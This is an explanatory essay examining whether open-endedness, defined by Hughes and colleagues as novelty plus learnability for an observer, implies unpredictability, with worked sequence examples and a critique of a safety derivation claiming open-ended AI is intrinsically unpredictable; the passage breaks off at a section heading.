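# Whether open-endedness defined as unpredictability to an observer can ever be predictable

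## The definition and the apparent contradiction

Open-endedness is the capacity of a process to keep producing new and interesting things indefinitely. Biological evolution and human technology are the usual examples. The term gained prominence in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, and AI researchers have since adopted it because they want systems that keep making discoveries. It long had many informal meanings but no agreed formal one. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) proposed that a system is open-ended, from the perspective of a given observer, if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. "Novel" here means, roughly, that they become less and less predictable. Other researchers now use this definition. For instance, *ROTATE* (2025),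 which concerns AI agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, uses the formulas for novelty and learnability as its standard for calling the training process open-ended.

On this wording, "predictable open-endedness" seems to be a contradiction in terms, like "married bachelor". If unpredictability is part of what the word means, an open-ended system is unpredictable by definition, and no advance in forecasting could change that. Hughes and colleagues describe open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design", and *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) bases a safety argument on the same definition. Whether the phrase is a contradiction depends on what the formulas require, particularly on who makes the predictions and when.

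### System, artifact, observer, loss

A system produces a sequence of artifacts, numbered in order of appearance. An artifact can be almost anything, such as an aircraft design, a proof, or a policy for playing Go (the rule by which a program picks its moves). In an informal example from Hughes and colleagues, the system is a research lab, the artifacts are its papers, and the observer is a student at a different lab. After reading papers 1 to t, the student has a model, meaning a set of expectations about the lab's work, and can use it to predict any later paper T. The loss, written loss(t, T), is a number that measures how wrong the prediction of artifact T is when the observer has seen artifacts 1 to t.

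The observer chooses the loss, and that choice alone determines what counts as interesting. A student who cares about methods but not fonts uses a loss that counts only errors about methods. But the observer must choose the loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise the student could ignore the lab's papers, invent a novel and learnable line of research, and credit the lab with it.

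The formulas compare expected losses, which are averages over the randomness in the system. An expected loss is like the student's average error across many identical copies of the lab, so a single lucky guess or unusual paper has little effect on it.

### The two conditions

The first condition is novelty:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{loss}(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{loss}(t,T)]$$

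The definition considers an observer who has seen only the first t artifacts. It requires that, for every t and every later artifact T, there is an artifact T′ after T that this observer would, on average, predict worse than T.

Because "there exists T′" comes after "for every t" and "for every T", T′ can depend on both t and T and may come much later than T. Expected losses of 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4 and so on therefore satisfy the condition, even though every other artifact is as easy as the first. The condition excludes a hardest artifact, after which nothing more difficult comes. Replacing "there exists" with a third "for every" would make the condition much stronger, since each artifact would have to be harder than the one before. Moving "there exists" in front of "for every T" would make it impossible to satisfy, because one artifact would have to come later than all the others.

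The second condition is learnability:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{loss}(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{loss}(t,T)]$$

This condition uses only "for all", so every additional artifact the observer sees must lower the expected loss on every future artifact, and one exception breaks it. Hughes and colleagues concede that this is "rather strict" and sketch a weaker version in which a longer history may fail to reduce the loss, but only with small probability.

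The strict version fails easily, as the paper's own example of a human reader shows. Someone who reads increasingly complex Wikipedia articles may find them both novel and learnable for a while. Eventually the reader's memory fills up and they start to forget earlier articles. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder, however much they have read since, and at that point the articles stop being open-ended for them.

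### Frozen and updating observers

Both conditions refer to the same observer, but they fix different variables. Novelty fixes t and lets T vary, so later artifacts are scored against the observer's model as it was at time t. Hughes and colleagues compare this with the economist G. Shackle's idea of "potential surprise", which is how surprised a person would be by an outcome if they still saw the world as they do today when it arrived. In their restatement, Sheth and colleagues say explicitly that novelty is relative to a "fixed observer predictive state".

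Learnability fixes T and lets t vary. It compares the observer with a later version of itself that has seen more artifacts, so it describes an updating observer, one that keeps learning from each new artifact.

A very simple system shows the difference in numbers. Let a counter move up or down by one at each step, according to the toss of a fair coin. The artifacts are its successive positions, and the loss is the squared error of the observer's prediction. The best prediction is always the last position seen. After that, each toss adds 1 to the expected squared distance, because the tosses are independent, so the expected loss is exactly T − t:

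| Observer has seen artifacts up to | Artifact 4 | Artifact 5 | Artifact 6 | Artifact 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| t = 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| t = 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Novelty concerns the rows, each of which shows the errors of one frozen observer. Here those errors grow without limit from left to right. Learnability concerns the columns, where the errors fall as the history gets longer. The counter meets both conditions, so by the letter of the definition it is open-ended for this observer. The definition may seem too permissive if it admits a system as simple as a coin and a counter.

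An observer who keeps watching and only ever predicts the next position has an expected loss of 1 at both the fifth step and the five-millionth. Those errors lie on a diagonal of the table, and neither condition compares them with one another. "Increasingly unpredictable" therefore describes how the artifacts of an open-ended system appear to an observer who has stopped learning.

### Why the definition needs both conditions

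The standard test cases come from research on curiosity in AI agents. Many such agents receive a reward for encountering whatever they fail to predict, and researchers noticed long ago that such an agent might never leave a television showing static. The experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a television in a simulated maze and gave agents an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed their learning. This happens because even a perfect model of a random process keeps making errors. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) describe this as the difference between epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which it can't.

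A definition based on unpredictability alone would count television static as open-ended. Hughes and colleagues use an example of two televisions to show how their definition avoids this.

The first television shows uniform random noise for ever. Shrink it to a single pixel that is white (1) or black (0) with equal probability, and let the observer predict the share of white frames so far. With squared error, the expected loss after t frames is

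$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{loss}(t,T)] = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{4t}$$

The quarter is the variance of the pixel itself, which is irreducible. The other term is the error in the observer's estimate, which shrinks as frames accumulate, so the total falls from 0.275 after ten frames to 0.2525 after a hundred. The television is learnable because a longer history always lowers the total. It is not novel, because T does not appear on the right-hand side, which means that the thousandth frame and the millionth are equally hard for a frozen observer to predict.

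Hughes and colleagues describe this television as losing its novelty once the observer's model has converged on the true distribution. Under their formula it has no novelty at all, since in this example the rows are flat from the first frame. They also write that the expectation "collapses" the aleatoric uncertainty, which is a little misleading, because averaging turns the noise in the loss into a constant rather than removing it. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) provides an example of such a constant. Half the cells of its simulated grid display 200 random binary pixels, redrawn at every visit, and prediction error there never falls below about 7.07, however long the training lasts. An observer can therefore keep making large errors forever without meeting any novelty, because novelty requires errors that rise.

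The second television has a remote control that periodically switches it to a randomly chosen distribution. Each switch may bring novelty, but the channels already seen give no information about the next one, so a longer history does not help the observer predict it, and learnability fails.

If every channel is drawn from the same distribution, and the expectation averages over that distribution, then all distant channels are equally hard for a frozen observer and novelty fails as well. A television that is novel but not learnable needs channels that become more variable. Suppose the brightness of frame T is random, independent of everything before it, with mean zero and variance T. An observer who always guesses zero has an expected loss of T. The rows of the table now rise for ever, while the columns are flat because someone who has watched a million frames predicts the next one no better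 than someone who has watched none.

Hughes and colleagues present their definition as a formal version of a remark by the open-endedness researcher Lisa B. Soros that observers of such a system will be surprised, but "in a way that makes sense in retrospect". The static does not become more surprising, and the wilder and wilder channels never come to make sense. The phrase "ever less predictable" leaves out the learnability half of the definition, which requires prediction to get better.

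### True by definition, and true of the world

Philosophers have a standard way of separating the claim that something is a contradiction in terms from ordinary factual claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) contrasts "Pediatricians are doctors" with "Pediatricians are rich". Anyone who knows what the words mean can see that the first is true, and denying it sounds unintelligible. Checking the second requires finding out how much money pediatricians have. Similarly, a bachelor is an unmarried man by definition, but whether "That bachelor is wearing a grey suit", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, is true depends on what the man is wearing.

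A statement is true by definition if it follows from the meaning of its words, so that no observation could refute it. A substantive claim could have turned out false and needs evidence or proof beyond the definition. "For any open-ended system, a frozen observer will always make worse predictions at some later time" is true by definition because it restates the novelty condition. "AlphaGo was open-ended for human experts" is substantive. Hughes and colleagues support it with evidence that DeepMind's program found winning moves that professionals would have thought improbable, and that people who studied its play improved their results against it. Evidence can also count against a claim of open-endedness. The seemingly endless novelty of AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world, began to level off after about a month of training.

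A statement can be true by definition without being obvious. A consequence of the two formulas may take several steps of mathematics to derive, but experiments can no more refute it than they can refute the formulas. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine doubted that anyone could separate truths by definition from truths of fact for words in general. His doubt has less force here because Hughes and colleagues stipulate a meaning in symbols, so what follows from it is a matter of proof. It regains its force if someone claims that the formulas capture what people already meant by "open-ended".

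### Three questions in one

The comparison with the married bachelor runs together three questions that need different kinds of answer.

Logic and the formulas should be enough to determine whether the definition excludes prediction by the same observer for whom the system is open-ended. But "prediction" must be defined first, because an observer can be frozen or updating, can predict one step ahead or a thousand, and can require a rough forecast or an exact one.

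The definition alone does not establish which real systems are open-ended, just as the definition of "bachelor" does not establish which men are married. Someone must show that a given laboratory, evolutionary process or AI agent meets the two conditions before applying their consequences to it. The conditions are also open to dispute. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) do not think they are the right ones, and offer a rival definition in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*.

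The analogy with the bachelor is weakest when we ask whether another observer could predict what this one cannot. A man is married or unmarried regardless of who is looking at him, but every loss in the two formulas belongs to a particular observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace and an oracle who already knows perfect play in Go. Neither would find any novelty in the designs or strategies that astonish human experts.

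## The argument that open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition

Hughes and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are harder to guide than an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent (a program that learns from rewards) because they are "increasingly unpredictable by design" and often have no clear objective to adjust. Hughes and colleagues also write that the products of open-ended foundation models will "by definition appear novel". On this view, anyone who promises a predictable open-ended system has misunderstood the term.

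The best argument for the view is about when decisions are made. Suppose a regulator must decide in January whether a laboratory may run an open-ended system for a year. The regulator will learn from the artifacts as they appear, but too late to inform that decision. For the purposes of the decision, the regulator is a frozen observer, one limited to what it knew in January, and the novelty condition is about frozen observers. Waiting doesn't help, because the condition holds for every time t. Whenever the regulator decides, each later artifact will eventually be followed by one that is harder to predict from what the regulator knew at that time.

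Hughes and colleagues compare their definition to Shackle's notion of potential surprise, which came out of a similar problem in economics. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, describes the version of this problem that risk analysts face. An analyst can use only what people know at the time, which may not include everything that eventually turns out to matter, and the gap can lead to surprises.

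Hughes and colleagues also trace potential surprise back to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where people can put numbers on the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. They write that, "somewhat imprecisely", an open-ended system induces Knightian uncertainty in an observer who is learning. This doesn't follow from their formulas. The coin-driven counter meets both conditions, yet its observer knows the odds of every future position, so it is a case of risk in Knight's sense. If the claim did follow, the argument would be much stronger, because an observer without any odds can hardly plan at all. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, emphasises that Shackle's measure uses plausibility rather than probability, whereas Hughes and colleagues reinterpret surprise as error under a statistical model. Their definition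 does share Shackle's fixed point of view, and the argument about the regulator depends only on that.

### The derivation

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, an earlier version of their paper on deploying open-ended agents, turned this idea into a short derivation. They start from the novelty condition, that for every t and T there is a later T′ with

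$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{loss}(t,T)] < \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{loss}(t,T')]$$

They then assume that a lower loss on an artifact corresponds to a higher probability of predicting it. If P(t, T) is the probability that the observer's model at time t gives to artifact T, the assumption is

$$\mathrm{loss}(t,T) < \mathrm{loss}(t,T') \iff P(t,T) > P(t,T')$$

This is true of cross-entropy, the example they give, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to what actually happened. From these two lines they conclude that for every t and T there is a later T′ with

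$$\mathbb{E}[P(t,T)] > \mathbb{E}[P(t,T')]$$

The observer's present model always assigns some later artifact a lower probability, on average. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning extends the result to "any observer at time t" and calls open-ended AI "intrinsically unpredictable". If that is right, nobody can judge in advance whether the system's artifacts will be safe.

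Another reason Sheth and colleagues expect unpredictability is that open-ended AI lacks an objective. A conventional reinforcement-learning agent has a reward function, so an observer can expect behaviour that earns high rewards. Lacking an objective may be a good reason to expect unpredictability from some systems, but it isn't part of the definition of open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues' first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, which had the clear objective of winning at Go. An argument from the definition alone therefore has to rely on novelty.

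*What If AI Never Stops Learning?* (2026), a summary from one co-author's institute, ELLIS Institute Tübingen, makes the milder claim that the future behaviour of these systems "becomes harder to predict" as they grow more creative and autonomous. "Harder" is a comparison, as in the novelty formula, whereas "intrinsically unpredictable" describes the system itself and mentions no observer.

### From one observer to any observer

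The "for every" in the novelty condition applies to t and T, not to observers. Someone has to choose an observer before using the formula, and Sheth and colleagues do so in their definition, which requires artifacts to be novel and learnable "for an observer". If a system is open-ended for a particular observer, that observer's frozen errors keep rising, but this doesn't imply that any other observer's do.

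Go provides counterexamples at both extremes of skill. The oracle with perfect play finds no novelty in policies that surprise human experts. The policies of AlphaZero, a later version of AlphaGo, become novel to an average player earlier in training than to an expert, but at some point their style is so unusual that the average player can't work out how to improve by studying them. The policies are then no longer learnable for that player, so the system is no longer open-ended for them. The policies may still be unpredictable to the player, but the system's open-endedness can't be the reason.

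One could try to defend "any observer" by excluding unreasonable ones. Hughes and colleagues call it an open question whether all "reasonable" observers would agree about which systems are open-ended. They suggest that observers would eventually agree if their predictions came to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs all computable hypotheses and favours the simple ones. This would need a proof, and eventual agreement is not enough, because both conditions apply from the first artifact onwards. Two observers whose predictions converge only after a thousand artifacts could still disagree about whether the strict definition holds.

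A better fix is to replace "any observer" with the people responsible for overseeing the system. They are the observers who matter for safety, where Hughes and colleagues also give priority to human observers. The derivation then applies to those people, provided that the system is open-ended for them. However, they may be able to consult a person or a program that predicts better than they do, and the formulas don't determine how good those predictions would be.

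### From higher loss to lower probability

The other problem is mathematical. Under cross-entropy, a lower loss means a higher probability for any single pair of predictions, but not necessarily for averages over many predictions. Suppose an observer always gives probability 0.5 to what actually happens with artifact A. With artifact B, the observer gives 0.9 to what actually happens four times in five, and 0.01 the rest of the time. B has the higher average loss, even though the observer gives a higher average probability to what happens with B.

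| | Artifact A | Artifact B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss (negative natural logarithm) | 0.69 | 1.01 |
| Mean probability | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Geometric mean of the probability | 0.50 | 0.37 |

B has both the higher expected loss and the higher mean probability, which would be impossible if the derivation were valid. This can happen because the logarithm is not linear. A prediction of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 and occurs one time in five, so it contributes 0.92 of B's total expected loss of 1.01, but it has almost no effect on the mean probability.

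The observer of B is overconfident, since predictions made with 90% confidence come true only 80% of the time. But an observer who knows the exact odds can get the same result. Suppose four out of five papers from a lab are follow-ups to its previous work, and the fifth is on one of 20 other topics, all equally likely. A student who knows this assigns a probability of 0.8 to a follow-up and 0.01 to each of the other topics. The expected loss is 1.10 and the mean probability is 0.64. Now suppose the list of other topics grows with each paper. With 2,000 topics the expected loss is 2.02, and with two million it is 3.40, while the mean probability stays at 0.64. If follow-ups also become slightly more common over time, and the list grows fast enough, the mean probability rises while the expected loss keeps increasing forever. Novelty then holds, and the conclusion of the derivation is false.

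Sheth and colleagues could easily fix this step by replacing the ordinary mean with the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n probabilities. Rising cross-entropy does imply a falling geometric mean, so the rest of the step can stay the same.

They could instead change the loss to one minus the probability, which would make their last line correct as it stands, but this would be a bad way to score an observer. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain is 60% likely, and her score is the probability she gave to whatever happens. She averages 0.52 if she reports 60%, and 0.6 if she claims to be certain of rain. Statisticians call such a scoring rule improper because it rewards people for misreporting their beliefs. Brehmer and Gneiting identify this rule with the "mean probability rate" used in machine learning, and show that the forecaster's best response is always to report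 zero or one.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that the logarithmic score is the only proper scoring rule, up to constants, that depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome. Yes-or-no questions are an exception because the probability of one answer fixes that of the other. So with more than two possible outcomes, any proper loss that satisfies Sheth and colleagues' assumption must be logarithmic, and their last step is invalid for that loss.

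None of this is reassuring about safety. A logarithmic loss heavily penalises an observer for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens, and a safety analyst would want to count such surprises. The repaired derivation therefore serves the purpose of Sheth and colleagues better than the original. But its conclusion is weaker than "intrinsically unpredictable" suggests, because the student in the example is right about four papers in five, however long the list of other topics becomes.

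### Showing that a real system qualifies

Even the repaired argument applies only if the system is open-ended for this observer, which is hard to establish for a real system. No finite record of a system can prove or disprove novelty, because the harder artifact that the condition requires may always come after the record ends.

Hughes and colleagues deal with this by introducing a time horizon, so a system can be open-ended for a month without being open-ended forever. The wording needs a small adjustment, because any finite run has an artifact with the highest expected loss, and nothing later in the run exceeds it. Still, the idea is clear enough to determine whether several systems are open-ended.

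For AdA, the artifacts are successive versions of the agent during training, and the observer is a person trying to predict what it will be able to do next. Its simulated world offers 25 billion task variants, and training favours those the agent can learn most from. Hughes and colleagues nevertheless consider AdA open-ended only over a horizon of about one month. They think its progress levels off because the variety of tasks and the size of the agent's neural network are limited, and they infer that with ten times as much computation it would almost certainly not be open-ended. Whatever the definition implies about unpredictability no longer applies to AdA once it stops being open-ended.

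POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, evolves a population of simulated environments together with agents that learn to cope with them. Hughes and colleagues credit its novelty to random mutations of the environments. Because each mutation is small, an environment's ancestry is a good guide to its features, which makes the system learnable. Like the coin-driven counter, POET takes many small random steps that lead far from anything the observer has seen. But POET can generate only certain kinds of terrain, and Hughes and colleagues expect its novelty to level off once its agents can solve them all.

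Hughes and colleagues argue that foundation models, the large models behind chatbots, are not open-ended when trained on a fixed dataset. An observer who can model the dataset eventually learns everything there is to learn about it, and only noise remains, as with the television showing static. They say such a model may seem endlessly surprising to a person because the data is broad and human memory is limited. They also point out that developers periodically retrain these models on new data, and that a model's output depends on the context it receives. Either of these could in principle make a larger system open-ended, though that would have to be shown for each such system.

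Sheth and colleagues accept this in principle, and classify autonomous and continually adapting agents as "traditional" AI unless those agents meet the definition. But they apply the definition less strictly when they use OpenClaw, an ecosystem whose community registry grew to more than 5,400 skills, to illustrate the growth of open-ended capabilities. We can't tell from the number of skills in a registry whether anyone's prediction errors are rising.

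### An attempt at a proof

*ROTATE* argues unusually explicitly that its system meets the definition of open-endedness. Caroline Wang, Arrasy Rahman and colleagues train an agent in games such as Overcooked, where players prepare and deliver dishes together. In each round, a generator produces a new teammate that the agent cooperates with badly. The agent then trains with this teammate and all the previous ones. The researchers treat the agent as the observer and the teammates as the artifacts. The loss is "cooperative regret", the difference between the score an ideal partner would achieve with a teammate and the score the agent achieves.

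They argue that novelty holds "by construction", because the generator chooses each teammate to maximise the agent's regret. But the generator works against a different version of the agent each round. It designs teammate 6 against the agent as it stands after round 5, and teammate 7 against the agent after round 6. Novelty requires some later teammate to be even harder than teammate 6 for the agent frozen after round 5. If the generator maximised regret perfectly, teammate 6 would be the hardest permissible teammate for that agent, so no later one could be harder and the novelty condition would fail. The actual generator is imperfect, and its objective includes terms that keep the teammates competent, so novelty might still hold in practice, but the construction doesn't guarantee it.

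The team's measurements do not settle the question of novelty. In most of the games, the highest regret reached in each round declines as training proceeds, and in one Overcooked kitchen it remains negative after the eighth round. These results don't rule out novelty, because each new teammate is compared with the latest agent, which has kept learning. A direct test would be to freeze the agent after, say, round 5 and measure its regret with every later teammate.

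The evidence for learnability is better. The agent's scores with a separate set of unfamiliar teammates improve over training, and a higher score with any given teammate means lower regret. An improving average on a test set is still weaker than the strict condition, which requires improvement with every future teammate the generator will produce.

If both conditions hold, the observer is the agent in the game, and its loss measures how badly it cooperates. People may find the same teammates much easier to understand. When Wang, Rahman and colleagues grouped the teammates from one kitchen by behaviour and watched replays of a typical example from each group, they could identify six styles of play, including specialists who pass onions across the counter. Recognising a style afterwards isn't the same as predicting it, but the agent's regret doesn't measure how well a person could do either.

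*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) makes a similar but looser claim. It describes an agent that experiments on its environment to learn how causes and effects change with hidden conditions. The paper says the agent's search for undiscovered causal relationships meets the novelty requirement, and calls the framework a step toward genuinely open-ended learning. But an agent can keep discovering new things without any frozen observer's prediction errors rising.

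### What survives

The argument also depends partly on whose definition one uses. Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards that take more and more information to obtain, with the average amount growing in proportion to time. In their main example, an agent faces an endless row of switches with hidden payoffs and must choose which ones to turn on. There is always something useful left to discover, but all the payoffs come from the same probability distribution, so before trying any switches the agent is no more uncertain about the millionth than about the second. It can also know at the start that about 16% of them are worth turning on. This definition doesn't require prediction error to rise, so the claim that open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition can at most be true of the term as Hughes and colleagues define it.

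If a system is open-ended for an observer, that observer can never predict all the later artifacts perfectly. This follows from their definition and needs no evidence. If the observer could predict them all perfectly, every loss would be zero, but novelty requires some losses to be higher than others. For the observer's present model, every later artifact is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict, though how much the errors must rise is a separate question. The regulator can rely on this in January if someone has shown that the system is open-ended for the regulator. But it describes the regulator's January model, and by February, if the system is learnable, the regulator's expected error on every artifact still to come will be lower.

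## How much unpredictability the formula requires

Novelty requires some later error to be larger than an earlier one, but it sets no minimum difference. Both conditions only compare expected losses with one another, so if they hold for a given loss, they also hold for that loss divided by a million. Sheth and colleagues restate the formula with the same comparisons and also set no minimum.

Novelty requires only that a frozen observer's expected losses on future artifacts have no largest value. Losses of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on meet this condition because they keep rising, although they never reach 1. Errors can therefore satisfy the condition without ever becoming large.

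### Four sequences

Suppose the artifacts are numbers, and each one is the previous number plus a random step. The steps are independent and average zero, and step k has variance v<sub>k</sub>. Under squared loss, the observer's best forecast of any later number is the last one seen, and its expected loss is the sum of the variances of the steps still to come:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{loss}(t,T)] = v_{t+1} + v_{t+2} + \dots + v_T$$

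As long as every step has some variance, this sum grows as T increases and shrinks as t approaches T, so both conditions hold however large or small the steps are. In the coin-driven counter, every step has variance 1. In the "settling sequence" used below, step k has variance 1/k², so the steps soon become tiny, and in the "widening sequence", step k has variance k.

A fourth sequence is mean-reverting, like the temperature of a room with a thermostat. Each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise with variance 1. The best forecast h steps ahead is 0.9<sup>h</sup> times the last value. *Forecasting the AR(1) Time Series Model*, a set of university course notes, gives the expected squared error of this forecast, which here is

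$$\frac{1-0.9^{2h}}{1-0.9^{2}}$$

This also rises with every extra step, so both conditions hold again. The table gives the expected squared errors of an observer frozen after 100 artifacts. These figures and the other worked examples below were calculated for this report from the published formulas and do not come from Hughes and colleagues.

| Sequence | 1 step ahead | 10 steps | 100 steps | Limit |
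|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling (variance 1/k²) | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0050 | 0.00995 |
| Mean-reverting | 1 | 4.62 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Counter (variance 1) | 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| Widening (variance k) | 101 | 1,055 | 15,050 | none |

The settling sequence is the most awkward case for the definition because it strictly qualifies as open-ended, yet most people would say that it had almost stopped after 100 steps. Its first step has a typical size of 1, but after 100 steps the observer's typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) stays below 0.1 for ever. Kolmogorov's inequality, a standard theorem about sums of independent steps, implies that the chance of the sequence ever moving more than 1 away from its hundredth value is below 1%.

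The forecast error for the mean-reverting series has a ceiling for a different reason. The econometrics notes *Forecast* explain that the error of a distant forecast converges to the variance of the series, which is 5.26 here. At that point the observer predicts no better than someone who knows the average and spread of the series but has never seen a value from it.

This series is also a problem for Hughes and colleagues' argument that a foundation model trained on a fixed dataset can't be endlessly novel. The argument works if the artifacts are independent draws. But the mean-reverting series satisfies the formula even though its rule and long-run distribution never change and an observer can know both from the start. It does so because its values depend on one another and old observations gradually go out of date.

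### The next artifact and the distant ones

For an observer who keeps watching, the expected error of the next forecast stays at 1 for both the counter and the mean-reverting series. It falls towards zero in the settling sequence and rises in the widening sequence, from 101 after a hundred artifacts to 10,001 after ten thousand. Next-step prediction can therefore improve, stay the same or get worse while both conditions hold.

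Even the widening sequence becomes easier to follow in one respect, because the forecast error grows more slowly than the distance from the starting point. After a hundred steps, the sequence is typically about 71 away from its starting point, and the typical error of the next forecast is about 10, or 14% of that distance. After ten thousand steps, the distance is about 7,071 and the error is about 100, or 1.4%.

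Predictions a few steps ahead can also remain useful. *Prediction intervals*, from a forecasting textbook, gives the typical error of a last-value forecast as growing with the square root of the horizon. For the counter, the typical error a hundred steps ahead is therefore only ten times the error one step ahead, whether the counter has produced a hundred artifacts or a million. A regulator who must approve a year of operation in advance needs long-range forecasts, but one who can inspect each artifact before permitting the next needs only a forecast of the next artifact, whose error the definition hardly restricts.

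### Requiring errors without limit

If small errors should not count, one could require that the frozen observer's expected loss eventually exceed any fixed limit. This excludes the settling and mean-reverting sequences and keeps the counter and the widening sequence.

But whether a system meets the requirement depends heavily on the choice of loss. Many natural losses have a maximum. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle who tries to predict how often AlphaZero's policies win against its own, and a predicted win rate can't be wrong by more than 1. In a foraging game that *ROTATE* uses, the highest possible score is 0.5, so the agent's regret can't exceed 0.5. Under the stricter rule, no sequence of teammates in that game could be open-ended for the agent, however inventive they were. Even the counter stops qualifying if the observer replaces each squared error e with e/(1 + e), which never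 reaches 1 but ranks any two errors in the same order.

Growth without limit can also be extremely slow. If step k has variance 1/k, an observer that stops learning after a hundred artifacts has an expected error of 0.69 a hundred steps ahead. The expected error reaches 10 only after about 2.2 million artifacts, and 100 after roughly 10<sup>45</sup>. For any practical purpose, this observer can forecast the sequence well, even though its expected error grows without limit.

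Specifying a rate of growth would solve this problem. Zhu and Van Roy's rival definition requires the information an agent needs for its rewards to grow in proportion to time. They prove that an endless row of slot machines whose average payoffs are drawn independently from one distribution doesn't qualify, because the average information needed grows no faster than the logarithm of time. But their measure counts only information that helps earn rewards, so it doesn't translate directly into a rule about prediction errors.

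### Probabilities instead of averages

The weaker version of learnability that Hughes and colleagues sketch, and consider more practical, puts a small number δ on the chance that a longer history fails to help:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{P}\big(\mathrm{loss}(t',T) \geq \mathrm{loss}(t,T)\big) < \delta$$

For the counter, this condition is stronger than the original. Suppose the observer predicts artifact 102, first after seeing 100 artifacts and then after seeing 101. The later forecast always has a squared error of 1, since one toss remains. The earlier one has a squared error of 0 if the last two tosses cancel out and 4 if they agree. On average the error falls from 2 to 1, as strict learnability requires, but half the time the extra artifact makes the forecast worse. The counter therefore fails the condition unless δ is more than a half, which is too high a probability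 to call "unlikely".

The other three sequences have the same problem. If their noise is Gaussian, the chance that one more artifact worsens a forecast approaches one half as the forecast gets more distant, because a single observation is only a small part of what the observer needs to know. Learning becomes dependable only when the new artifacts cover most of the gap. For example, with Gaussian steps of variance 1, an observer who sees 99 of the 100 steps remaining before artifact T has only about a 6% chance of doing worse than before. Hughes and colleagues consider letting δ depend on t, t′ and T, and the counter could pass if δ were large for small amounts of extra history.

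They also suggest treating novelty in the same way, so that errors are unlikely to fall as T increases, but they give no formula. One reading keeps "there exists a T′" and requires the error on T′ to be larger than the error on T with high probability. The counter and the widening sequence pass, because a sufficiently distant artifact is almost certain to lie further from the frozen forecast than artifact T does. The mean-reverting series fails, because two distant values are about equally likely to have the larger error. The settling sequence also fails, because it barely moves between distant artifacts. This reading passes and fails the same sequences as a requirement for unlimited errors, but it depends only on which of two errors is larger, so replacing e with e/(1 + e) doesn't affect it.

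### Counting bits

Hughes and colleagues restate the definition in terms of compression in an appendix. The observer uses what it has seen so far to encode each artifact as a string of bits, and a longer string means a more surprising artifact. Novelty requires that, for a frozen observer, a later artifact always needs a longer string. Learnability requires that more history always shortens the string. They conjecture that this version is equivalent to the original definition "under appropriate conditions".

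Taken literally, the formula is far more demanding, because strings have whole numbers of bits. Every artifact the observer sees must shorten the encoding of every future artifact, and the smallest possible saving is one bit. An observer who has seen t artifacts can still see T − 1 − t more before artifact T. Each saves at least one bit, so the present encoding of artifact T must have at least T − 1 − t bits. This minimum grows without limit as T increases, so any system that meets the learnability condition also meets the novelty condition.

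All four sequences fail this test if the observer encodes them efficiently. A hundred tosses ahead, the counter can be in 101 positions, and 7 bits can identify any of them, but the condition requires at least 99. A system passes if its artifact T is the complete record of the first T coin tosses. After t tosses, the observer needs T − t bits to encode that artifact, which rises with T and falls by one with each toss. This system is open-ended under the compression version, even though it consists only of coin tosses.

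The length of a compressed string therefore doesn't separate discoveries from accumulated luck. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) instead measures how much further an observer can expect to compress its data after adding an object to them. By this measure, a random object contributes only irreducible noise, since it has no regularities that would help compress other data.

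The conjecture is more plausible for average code lengths, which can be fractions of a bit. Hughes and colleagues also allow imperfect reconstruction up to a fixed tolerance, and this finally gives the definition a sense of scale. For bell-shaped noise with variance V, the average number of bits needed to describe an artifact with mean squared error D is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{V}{D}$$

or zero if V is no greater than D. Set D at 0.01. An observer of the settling sequence then needs no bits at all from the hundredth artifact onwards, because its forecast is already good enough for everything to come, and novelty fails. The mean-reverting series still passes, rising from 3.3 bits for the next value towards a ceiling of 4.5. The counter needs 3.3 bits for the next position and 6.6 for the position a hundred steps ahead.

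But Hughes and colleagues then try to make the definition independent of the tolerance by considering the whole curve relating error to the number of bits. They suggest requiring either that the error rise from artifact to artifact at every number of bits, or that the area under the curve increase. For bell-shaped noise and squared error, both proposals reduce to the original formula. The lowest error achievable with R bits is V/4<sup>R</sup>, and the area under the curve is about 0.72V, so each rises exactly when V does, and the settling sequence again counts as open-ended.

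### Subtracting the noise

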